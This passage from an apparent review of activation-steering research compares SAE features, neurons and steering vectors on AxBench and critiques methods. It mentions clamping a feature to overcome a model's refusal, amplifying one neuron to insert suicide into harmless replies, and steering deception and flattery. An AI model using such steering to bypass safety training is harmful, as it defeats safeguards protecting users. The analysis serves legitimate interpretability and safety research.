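| Method | Average | 2B model, layer 10 | 2B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 |
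|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an elaborate instruction to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and the researchers put this instruction before the user's request. Full fine-tuning retrains all the model's weights on examples of the concept, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues did full fine-tuning only for the smaller model and 20 concepts. A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues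 introduced, learns one direction per concept and trains that direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

Features did badly against prompting, which beat them in 94.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Even the difference-in-means vector, which takes one subtraction to compute, beat them in 58.7%. The prompting score was about half again as high on the larger model, but the feature score did not change. Wu and colleagues steered by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream. When they tried Anthropic's clamping procedure instead, the average score fell to about 0.09.

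The ReFT-r1 result matters most for localisation. ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction, yet it scored more than three times as high as SAE features, so the features can't have failed simply because one direction is too little to control a concept. Either the SAEs hadn't learned the right directions or the researchers had matched them to the wrong concepts. However, ReFT-r1 learned from examples of each concept that the SAEs never saw. GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples and also graded the replies, so ReFT-r1 could have learned GPT-4o-mini's version of the concept.

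Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison might also come out differently for harmful concepts. Gemma is unlikely to refuse a prompt to mention rental services, but a safety-trained model may well refuse to write a fraudulent email. Clamping a feature overcame Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal of such a request. AxBench doesn't test how prompting and steering compare when a model would refuse the prompt.

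### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu and colleagues suspected that some labels were wrong, so they also chose features by testing them on text. For each concept, they used 144 short texts, half of which contained it, and picked the feature whose activity best separated the two halves. This improved detection, raising the chance that a text with the concept would rank above one without it from 0.695 to 0.917, where guessing gives 0.5. But these features were no better at getting the model to write about the concept, and the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

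Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation: the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it. To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then take the tokens on which the feature is most active. The input score is the share of these that are on the list.

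The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and push the feature hard. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}.$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the model will output one of the feature's words next.

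One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A later feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Across 6,800 features in the two Gemma models, high input scores were typical of the early layers and high output scores of the late ones, and few features scored high on both. Those that did often produced a word that accompanies the expected one, as when a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

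Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text, from 0.5–0.6 per passage to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random had no effect. This test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether those tokens become likely. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks the steered text for the concept named in the label.

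On AxBench, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement for the 9-billion-parameter model, but only part of it comes from the filter. At layer 20, the original score was 0.191. Their rerun without any filter gave 0.293, and the strictest filter raised this to 0.546. At layer 31, the three figures are 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470, so about three quarters of the gain there came from rerunning the test. They suggest the rerun scored differently because they had to draw new instructions or because the judge is unstable. If so, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between scores from separate studies is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

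The filter also changes which concepts are in the average. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept, whereas the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. The filter works well for choosing which features to steer, but it is less help to someone who needs to control a particular concept whose feature has a low output score.

Later work supports the distinction. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then tests both descriptions. It tests the first by writing texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not, and the second by intervening on the feature and checking which tokens become more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, 70.7% had descriptions that differed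 in meaning, though the difference can be small. The paper's example is a feature that is active on cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", which neither "cats" nor "cuteness" describes properly. Choosing features with the agent's help also gave better steering on AxBench concepts than filtering by output score.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions about choosing features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which raised AxBench-style scores in all three models tested, most in the smallest.

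### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the feature labels in a reply to AxBench published in May 2026. They matched features to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums, instead of asking a language model to guess what each feature means. To find matches, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which a feature was active. A good match is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They kept only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores, and took the 50 best matches.

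The researchers tested each match on 20 instructions with Gemma-2-9B. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature and scored it on instructions they had not used to choose it. For several forums, the features scored close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6, but still below prompting. The method also worked at a layer the researchers had not used to develop it, but it failed with Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well at all.

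The choice of features mattered more than the steering strength, the SAEs' sparsity or the output-score filter. The selected features beat random ones even when both kept their old labels, and the new labels accounted for much of the remaining gain. The strength probably didn't make the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say that they chose it for each concept. And when Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random features under the old Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely in line with AxBench's. Using SAEs with fewer active features per token made little difference, and the output-score filter brought only a modest gain.

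Part of that last gain comes from easier concepts. A tag like "baseball" is simpler to write about than a typical Neuronpedia label, and prompting scores went up with the new labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept grade alone, which suggests that the labels describe what the features produce. The remaining gap is mostly in fluency and relevance. They describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, and doubt that it is very useful in production.

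The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 randomly drawn concepts, while the feature scores come from popular topics for which the researchers had already found a closely matching feature. Nobody trained LoRA on the new topics, where its score might have been higher, as prompting's was.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results also appear to conflict with AxBench. Wu and colleagues picked features by how well they detect a concept, and this did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen did much the same and got good steering, even without the output score. One likely reason is that AxBench needed a feature for every concept, however poor the best candidate, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches. Another is that they looked for features active throughout a post. A feature active in most of a discussion of baseball probably represents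 the subject, while one active only once may just represent a word. If this is right, detection is a useful guide for broad, common topics with a dedicated feature, and a poor one for everything else.

### Steering vectors across fifty behaviours

AxBench includes the side effects of steering in a single overall score. Bas and Novak (2025) report them separately in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, which tests steering vectors rather than single units. For each of 50 behaviours, they built a vector in Llama 3.1 8B by taking the average activations on prompts that encourage the behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that discourage it. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 0 to 100.

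Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Mean coherence was 49.3, against about 88 for the prompted models. Steered models often dropped the user's question and talked about the steered behaviour instead. Coherence approached zero at the highest steering strengths, so if these averages across all trials include those strengths, they overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. However, AxBench found the same general pattern, with relevance falling steadily as strength increased for every method.

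The grades for the behaviours themselves depended heavily on the type of behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply it with knowledge. For example, a vector can make Llama gloomy but can't make it recall what Marie Curie discovered. If they are right, harmful dispositions would be among the easiest things to steer, which would be bad for safety.

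The misalignment result needs some caution because a loss of coherence can be mistaken for hallucination, which was one of the most steerable behaviours. In one comparison, steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting. But a model whose coherence has halved will say many false things whether or not the vector represents a tendency to make things up. The trait grade alone can't separate the two causes, which is why AxBench gives a broken reply 0 however strongly it shows the concept. Some studies of malicious behaviour exclude answers below a minimum coherence score.

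### Scoring against unsteered text

AxBench doesn't compare a steered reply with what the model would have written anyway. This hardly matters for most concepts. If the concept is rental services, for example, an unsteered explanation of natural selection doesn't mention it and would score 0. But another of the benchmark's concepts is statements about the nature and condition of entities, which describes a lot of prose. A feature with that label could score well even if steering with it had no effect. Also, when the unsteered reply would score 0, a feature that pushes text away from its concept gets the same score as one with no effect.

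Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a judge that sees both versions. Their main subject is a new kind of SAE, which they train on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. To test steering, they have Qwen3.5-9B continue the same prompt with and without the feature turned up. The judge grades how far the text has moved towards the concept, $C$, where 50 means no change and lower values mean movement away. It also grades how well coherence has survived, $H$, from 0 to 100. The score is

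$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right).$$

An unchanged text has $C = 50$ and $H = 100$ and scores 50. The comparison accounts for concepts that are already present, without counting faults in the model's ordinary writing against steering.

The formula penalizes broken text much less than the harmonic mean does, though. If the concept dominates a continuation that has become unusable ($C = 100$, $H = 0$), the score is 70, whereas AxBench would give it 0. A continuation that moves clearly towards the concept with mild damage ($C = 75$, $H = 75$) scores slightly lower, at 69.4. The formula also doesn't grade relevance separately.

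Wang and colleagues also keep the highest score among all the strengths they tried for each feature. They say they follow AxBench, but they do not test the chosen strength on a held-out half of the prompts, as AxBench does. As in the example of the feature that does nothing, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so an average a little above 50 would not show that the features work. The ranking of different SAEs is more trustworthy, since all went through the same search. SAEs trained to reconstruct whole passages ranked highest.

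### What the judge can miss

Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies in which the concept was obvious but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it 0. With a feature labelled "ornithology" turned up, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney that described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. With "cavalry" turned up, it responded to a sentence about a chicken by discussing a horse. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a single 0 makes it 0. Each of these replies got 1 for fluency and 1 for relevance, so a concept grade of 1 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher marks than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scales, but the trial did not clearly show that the judge favoured one method over another.

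Judges agree with each other reasonably well. Liu and colleagues had a second language model regrade their agent's descriptions of features. The two models agreed on whether a description passed in 87.1% of cases when it covered what a feature promotes, and in 80.4% when it covered how that relates to what activates the feature. Grading these descriptions may be harder than grading a reply, though.

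The AxBench rubric doesn't check whether a reply is accurate. Its relevance grade covers only whether the reply is on the topic of the instruction. In one example, Gemma was steered with a feature for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and it described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants and attendees. The reply got 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, or 1.2 overall, although the biology is nonsense. Scores from this rubric therefore can't show that a steered model gives correct information on any subject, dangerous or not.

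The concept grade also doesn't distinguish mentioning a subject from endorsing it. The reply about "Bonsoir" got full marks for alcohol because it advised the user to drink responsibly.

### Wrong labels and negative results

Turning up a feature may fail to produce its labelled concept for several reasons. The model may not represent the concept along any single direction. The SAE may have missed the direction, or learned it as a feature with a different label. Or the label may correctly describe what activates the feature, but not what the feature does. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores at least partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

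Labels that don't describe what a feature produces could account for the average score Wu and colleagues found in AxBench. In Liu and colleagues' sample, about 29% of the reliably described features had the same meaning at both ends. Suppose that in AxBench, too, only 29% of labels described what the feature produces, and that those features scored 0.56 while the rest scored 0. The average would be 0.16, almost exactly what Wu and colleagues found. The average would also be 0.16 if every feature steered equally weakly. But the gain from Arad and colleagues' filter at layer 20 suggests that the first case is closer to the truth, and that a minority of features steer well while many don't.

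A positive result is much less affected by this problem. If steering with a feature brings out the concept more than steering with a random feature or not steering at all, the feature is sufficient to produce the concept, whatever its label. A safety team that steers with a feature labelled "biological weapons" and sees no change has learned much less. Before concluding that the model has no single unit for the topic, the team would have to check what the feature does produce, and then try features whose labels don't mention weapons.

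## Amplifying one neuron tied to suicide

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, amplified one neuron in each of three language models, without using a sparse autoencoder. The models began to bring up suicide in their replies to harmless requests, which is one of the clearest positive results for a harmful topic. Most of the paper is about other neurons, which affect whether a model refuses harmful requests.

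### Finding the neurons and turning them up

The three models are the 1.7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Kazemi and colleagues read the passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, that most activated individual neurons. In each model they picked one neuron whose top passages were mostly about suicide or self-harm. These passages are ordinary prose, such as news reports, biographies, history and medical research. Many are top passages in all three models, so the neurons seem to respond to much the same thing. A few of the passages for the two larger models are mainly about murder or an unexplained death.

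Qwen3 uses gated feed-forward blocks, in which a neuron's activity is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. On texts about suicide, two of the neurons become positive and the one in the 8-billion-parameter model becomes negative, so amplifying that neuron means making its activity more negative.

The researchers added a constant $m$ to the neuron's activity at every token, in the prompt as well as the reply:

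$$h_j' = h_j + m.$$

The feed-forward block adds $h_j w_j$ to the residual stream, so this change adds the fixed vector $m\,w_j$ at every token. It has the same form as steering with a feature's direction, except that the direction comes from the model's own weights.

They tried a range of strengths on 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean. The models always generated the most likely next token, so each prompt gave one reply per strength. A Claude model judged whether each reply mentioned the concept, was coherent, and was relevant to the prompt. Nearly all 20 prompts produced a reply that mentioned suicide at one or more strengths, and most produced one that was also coherent and relevant. In one published example, the smallest model wrote a three-sentence story, as the user had asked, but the story was about suicide.

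This result is a little surprising because Kazemi and colleagues chose the neurons by what activates them, and Arad and colleagues had found that features that detect a concept often don't make the model produce it. These neurons did both, possibly because all three are in the later layers of their models, where Arad and colleagues found most of the features with a strong effect on output.

The prompts may also have helped, because a poem or short story can easily take up a grim theme and still do what the user asked. It would be harder to work suicide into an explanation of natural selection, the sort of request AxBench uses, without losing relevance.

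### Counting successes across strengths

Kazemi and colleagues report their results as cumulative counts. If $S_m$ is the set of prompts that succeed at strength $m$, the count at that strength is

$$N(m) = \Big|\bigcup_{m' \le m} S_{m'}\Big|,$$

the number of prompts that have succeeded at that strength or any lower one. A prompt that succeeds once stays in the count from then on.

Here is an invented example with 20 prompts and three strengths, in which each strength works on different prompts.

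| Strength | Prompts that succeed at this strength | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 6 | 13 |
| High | 5 | 18 |

The final count is 18 of 20 prompts (90%), but no single strength worked on more than 7 (35%). In this example, the count keeps rising even though the neuron becomes less effective as the strength increases.

A cumulative count can never fall, so the curve would stay flat even when a neuron is pushed too far and the output collapses. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) studies this collapse in detail. The curves for mentions and for coherent, relevant replies can also count different replies to the same prompt. For example, a prompt might produce a good story about suicide at a moderate strength and gibberish containing the word at a high one, but it would still count as coherent and relevant at the high strength.

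The cumulative count exceeds the count at the best single strength by more when different prompts need different strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covers 150 concepts and 50 prompts in three small models, including the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. When results for all concepts and prompts were combined, the success rate was low at every strength. The range of strengths that worked varied substantially between concepts, and less between prompts. Kazemi and colleagues tested only one concept, so the count at their best single strength may not be far below the cumulative count, but they don't report it.

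Judging errors accumulate too. Suppose the judge wrongly finds the topic in 5% of replies, and each prompt is tested at 20 strengths. If the errors are independent, the chance that a prompt is wrongly counted at least once is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The actual chance would be lower because neighbouring strengths often give similar replies.

The rubric makes such errors more likely. It names the concept to look for, states that a feature in the model was amplified, and accepts indirect references such as metaphors for death, which many poems about the ocean contain. The judge also rated how prominent the topic was, from "none" to "dominant", but the published counts don't use this rating, so a single dark image counts as much as a story entirely about suicide.

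A cumulative count is still the right measure for some purposes. For example, someone trying to get harmful text out of an open model can try many strengths and keep whichever reply works. The case for sufficiency also doesn't depend on a high success rate at one strength. Even 7 sound replies about suicide out of 20 would be far more than we would expect from an unsteered model answering harmless prompts.

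### What the experiment leaves out

For these neurons, the paper and its appendix report no results at a fixed strength, no comparison with random neurons, and no ablation.

The comparison would amplify a random neuron until it added a vector of the same length to the residual stream. Later experiments on features for malicious characters include this kind of control. Random neurons would be very unlikely to produce coherent stories about suicide on most of the prompts, but they might account for some of the vaguer mentions.

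Even a random control would not show whether amplifying these neurons also introduced other concepts, such as murder, grief or hospitals, because the judge checked only for suicide. Kazemi and colleagues don't report how amplifying the neurons affects the models' general abilities.

An ablation would need different prompts, ones that call for the topic, such as a request to summarise a news report about a suicide. If the model did just as well with the neuron set to zero, it would not depend on that neuron. This is a real possibility, since Gurnee and colleagues' largest model barely depended on its French neuron.

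It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary use, because in at least one published example the researchers pushed the neuron beyond the highest activity they list for it on natural text. That example shows what the neuron can do without establishing its usual role.

The three models come from one developer, which probably trained them on similar data, so the results are not independent replications. Kazemi and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say it is an open question whether the result extends to other harmful concepts and model families. They don't report how many candidate neurons they tried, so the paper doesn't show how common such neurons are.

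Suicide may be unusually easy to control through a single neuron because it comes up often in news and medicine and has a recognisable vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have their own SAE feature. If neurons follow a similar pattern, a specialised harmful topic is less likely to have its own neuron.

### A topic is not a body of knowledge

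The experiment tests only whether a model writes about a topic, although Kazemi and colleagues describe their neurons as evidence that harmful knowledge can be localised. A model can write a story in which someone dies by suicide without having any dangerous information. The judge did not check whether the replies contained any facts, let alone whether these were correct or could help someone do harm. Most of the passages that activate the neurons most strongly only report a death, so they don't suggest a store of dangerous information either.

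The experiment does not show a harmful disposition either. A model disposed to encourage self-harm would give bad advice to a user in distress, and none of the three questions put to the judge is about such advice.

A simpler possible explanation is that the neuron makes a family of related words more likely, and once one of them appears, the rest of the model continues the text sensibly, as it would after any other word. The neuron would then determine only the theme of the stories, and their coherence would come from the whole model.

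Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argued for a similar view of neurons said to store facts. They took a method that other researchers had used to trace facts to a handful of neurons and applied it to grammar. In BERT, an early language model from Google, the method traced the difference between singular "this" and "that" and plural "these" and "those" to two neurons. Since the method finds a few neurons for a rule of grammar as well as for a fact, finding them is weak evidence that they store knowledge of the world. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks hold "token expression patterns", complex regularities in when words appear. A neuron that brings suicide into a poem about the sea could well hold such a pattern.

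### Steering single units in TopK language models

Other researchers had already steered text with one unit of a model, without an SAE, but in models built for the purpose. In *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), the model keeps only the 64 largest values of the hidden state at most layers and sets the rest to zero. The researchers phase in this restriction over the first fifth of training. The finished model has some of the sparseness of an SAE, which makes a separate dictionary unnecessary. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the state that passes from layer to layer, which in an ordinary transformer would be one dimension of the residual stream.

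To find promising units, Takahashi and colleagues listed the tokens that activate each unit strongly and measured how similar the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the model's input) were to each other. They sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pairs in bin $i$, weighted by how common the tokens are. A low value was supposed to mean that the tokens belong together. In fact it means only that the pairs are about equally similar. If every pair had a similarity of 0.9, the entropy would be 0, but it would also be 0 if every pair had a similarity of 0.05. The researchers then read the tokens and labelled the units by hand, which should have caught the second kind.

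Their intervention was almost the same as Kazemi and colleagues'. They added a constant to one unit at every token and had the model continue "Once upon a time". The paper shows one continuation each for work, numbers, history and science. The history unit produced a passage about Greeks and Romans, and the science unit a story about scientists. The "work" text is mostly about engines and a power plant, while the "number" text is a broken string of number words. On AxBench's scale, the number text would presumably get full marks for the concept but 0 overall. The paper reports no success counts or coherence scores, so this is weaker evidence than the suicide experiment, though it supports the same basic point about sufficiency.

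The sparse design also lowered accuracy. The largest model scored 32.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, compared with 64.1% for an ordinary model of the same width and depth. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences on such tests as just a few points, but this one is 31.5 points. Kazemi and colleagues' result is more striking because nobody had designed Qwen3 to have steerable units.

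### Harmful prompts and their harmless twins

Two other results from 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause harmful output and found very small effects at the finest scale. They tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words. For example, one prompt asks for help teaching children to use firearms, and the other asks the same about computers.

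For each pair, they ran the model on both prompts, then ran the harmful one again with one component's activations replaced by those from the harmless run. If $P_{\text{hf}}$ and $P_{\text{hl}}$ are the next-token probabilities for the harmful and harmless prompts, and $P^*$ those after the swap, the component's indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{hf}} - P_{\text{hl}}\rVert_1 - \lVert P^* - P_{\text{hl}}\rVert_1.$$

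The distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences for each token. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) after the harmless prompt and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) after the harmful one. The distance is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0. If the swap changes the second set to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the distance falls to 0.8 and the effect is 0.2.

Swapping a whole feed-forward block in a late layer had an effect of about 0.15 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to follow instructions. When Ganguli and Moraffah swapped small groups of neighbouring coordinates instead, the average effects were on the order of 0.0001, and in most of the models no layer stood out significantly.

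They take this as confirmation that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output. That doesn't follow, since one would expect effects too small to stand out if the cause were spread across many units. But their averages don't show that it is spread out either. Suppose a block's effect of 0.15 is the sum of the effects of 1,000 small groups. The average is 0.00015 whether all the groups contribute equally or one contributes the whole 0.15 and the other 999 nothing. Only the results for individual groups could distinguish these cases.

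The experiment also has a different aim, which is to measure what makes the next token after a harmful request differ from the one after a harmless request. That difference may have more to do with whether the model complies than with any topic. The experiment moves activations only to values that the model reaches on a real prompt, whereas Kazemi and colleagues could change their neurons' activations by any amount.

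### Suppressing a concept in the residual stream

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) studied individual dimensions of the residual stream in four open models. For each concept, they found the dimensions that tend to have the same sign, positive or negative, across words for that concept. They then flipped those signs while the model ran and measured how much the scores of the concept's words as possible next tokens changed.

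The concepts (animals, numbers, colours, food and countries) were harmless. Flipping the signs usually lowered the scores by 5 to 24 points, but only after Nalagatla and colleagues had flipped roughly 200 to 500 dimensions, out of 2,560 to 5,120 depending on the model. Flipping the same number of random dimensions lowered the scores much less, as did flipping another concept's dimensions, excluding those shared with the target. The suicide experiment lacks controls like these. However, the concept was hard to suppress in two cases, animals in Mistral 7B and countries in Qwen3-32B. Nalagatla and colleagues measured only the scores, and do not claim that the method gives fluent text without the concept.

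Bringing a concept into the text required different dimensions from those that detect it. Forcing the detecting dimensions towards their expected signs had no effect, because most already had them. The researchers used the output weights to find the signs that would favour the concept's words, then pushed 150 to 300 coordinates inside the attention blocks of several middle layers. They used one group of settings per model for all twelve concepts and tested each concept on four prompts. An LLM judge counted a trial as a success only if the text referred to the concept and was at least as fluent as the unsteered version. Success rates were 60% to 77%. Unlike a cumulative count, these rates show how often a fixed setup works.

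### One neuron writes to many dimensions

A neuron's output vector $w_j$ generally has an entry for every dimension of the residual stream, so changing one neuron changes thousands of dimensions together. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between the findings that one neuron could be enough to introduce a topic and that it takes hundreds of dimensions to suppress a topic.

Suppose a residual stream has four dimensions, with values $(1, -2, 1, 2)$, and a neuron has output vector $(-0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$. Raising the neuron's activity by 6 adds $(-3, 3, -3, -3)$ to the stream and gives $(-2, 1, -2, -1)$, which flips all four signs. This intervention changes one unit if we count neurons, but four if we count residual dimensions.

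The same point applies to Ganguli and Moraffah's result. They call their units neurons, but judging by their notation, they swapped parts of the feed-forward block's output, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together. Their example is a model with 2,048 output coordinates, split into groups of two. If a neuron's vector is spread evenly over the coordinates, one group carries 2/2,048, or about 0.1%, of its squared length. Even if a single neuron were responsible for all the harmful output, swapping one group would barely change that neuron's contribution.

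Arora and colleagues needed far fewer units when they switched from output coordinates to hidden neurons, which supports this explanation. They also found small sets of neurons for individual steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. TopK models fit the pattern too, since a single coordinate of the state passed between their layers can steer the text. This is probably because the model applies a non-linear function to each coordinate, which gives it a special status that a residual dimension normally lacks.

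The choice of unit can't explain everything, because Arora and colleagues still needed around 200 hidden neurons to account for subject-verb agreement. Introducing a topic also differs from removing one, because a single strong push may be enough to introduce it, while removing it means blocking every route by which it could reach the output. Nalagatla and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen3-32B. Flipping a concept's dimensions three quarters of the way through the model's 64 layers did not lower the scores, but flipping them near the end did. They think the layers in between rebuilt the concept from the earlier text.

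## How hard one neuron can be pushed before the text breaks down

The suicide neurons changed what the models wrote about, but cumulative counts don't measure how strong a push must be to have an effect, or how strong it can get before it ruins the text. Liu tried to measure both limits and predict them in advance. In the clearest cases, which are harmless, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add, and one in Qwen3-4B makes it answer English questions in Chinese.

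### Measuring a push against the residual stream

Adding the same constant to two neurons can have very different effects. Raising a neuron's activity by $t$ adds $t\,w$ to the residual stream $r$, where $w$ is the neuron's output vector. How much this matters depends on how long $w$ is and how long the stream already is, so Liu measures the push as a ratio:

$$g = \frac{t\,\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

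Suppose the stream has length 100. Raising a neuron by 50 gives $g = 1$ if its output vector has length 2, but only $g = 0.25$ if the vector has length 0.5.

Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, which keeps its direction but discards its overall length. What counts is therefore how far the push turns the stream towards $w$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $r$ and $t\,w$ form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. The new stream is the long side, and the cosine of its angle to $w$ is

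$$\cos\theta = \frac{t\,\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + t^2\lVert w\rVert^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

This cosine, called the alignment, is 0 before the push and approaches 1 as the neuron's vector grows much larger than everything else in the residual stream.

| Push $g$ | Alignment |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

Doubling the push from 1.5 to 3 raises the alignment by only 0.12. In six models, the measured alignment matched the formula to two decimal places at every strength. This match confirms the geometry, but it doesn't show that any particular alignment changes what a model writes. The formula has to be corrected for a few neurons that were already strongly active and did not start at right angles to the stream.

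### The window between too little and too much

Liu uses two thresholds to describe steering. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the text breaks down. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if its trigger is below its ceiling, and the gap between them is its control window.

Given "3 + 4 =", Llama kept adding until the multiplication neuron's alignment reached about 0.3, then switched abruptly to "3 × 4 = 12". The output began to break down at about 0.75, and Liu puts the upper limit near 0.84. In terms of $g$, the usable range is 0.31 to about 1.55, so the strongest usable push is about five times the weakest. The language neuron has almost the same range, with alignments from 0.32 to 0.84. A third neuron, in Qwen3.5-2B, needs an alignment of about 0.6 to make the model describe every simple sum as "mathematically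 impossible".

For both the multiplication and the language neuron, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer, a control the suicide experiment lacked. These were matched by the size of the constant that gives $g = 1$. None of them caused the switch, and the model went on adding correctly or writing fluent English. With only ten neurons tested, up to 28% of the layer's neurons could still have the same effect (95% confidence interval). Pushing the language neuron also caused the switch on every prompt that told the model to answer only in English.

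So each neuron is sufficient for its switch, unlike most others in its layer, but earlier work suggests that it may not be necessary. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that removing up to 200 neurons that respond to the difference between English and Chinese had no effect on the output language, while adding a single direction to the residual stream switched Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. This isn't a direct test of Liu's neuron, which is in an earlier layer, because the 50 highest-ranked language neurons were all in the model's last four layers. The direction also worked in only 3 of the 19 models tested.

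The trigger also depends on how much text the model writes. Within its window, the language neuron acts on the first token, but near the lower edge it takes longer. As the alignment rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the delay fell from 96 tokens to 1. The trigger would therefore be higher if measured over ten tokens than over a hundred. The multiplication neuron never took effect before the eighth token, however hard Liu pushed it.

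When Liu stopped steering partway through a reply, the model mostly went back to adding but usually kept writing in Chinese. By then the neuron was no longer causing the Chinese. When given a Chinese opening and no steering, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after its usual opening. The suicide neurons may likewise start stories that the model then continues without steering.

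Some behaviours may have no single neuron that controls them. Liu scanned 1,200 neurons for one that would turn ordinary prose answers into JSON, a structured data format, and found none. A faster test of 57,344 neurons found many that made an opening brace more likely, but none that produced valid JSON on most prompts. A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. The best candidates succeeded on two of twelve lists, both of which already began with their largest number.

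### Testing the predictions

As Liu acknowledges, the rule that the trigger must be below the ceiling is close to a definition. "Coherent control" means that the behaviour changes before the text collapses. The rule becomes a theory only if someone can work out the two thresholds before steering.

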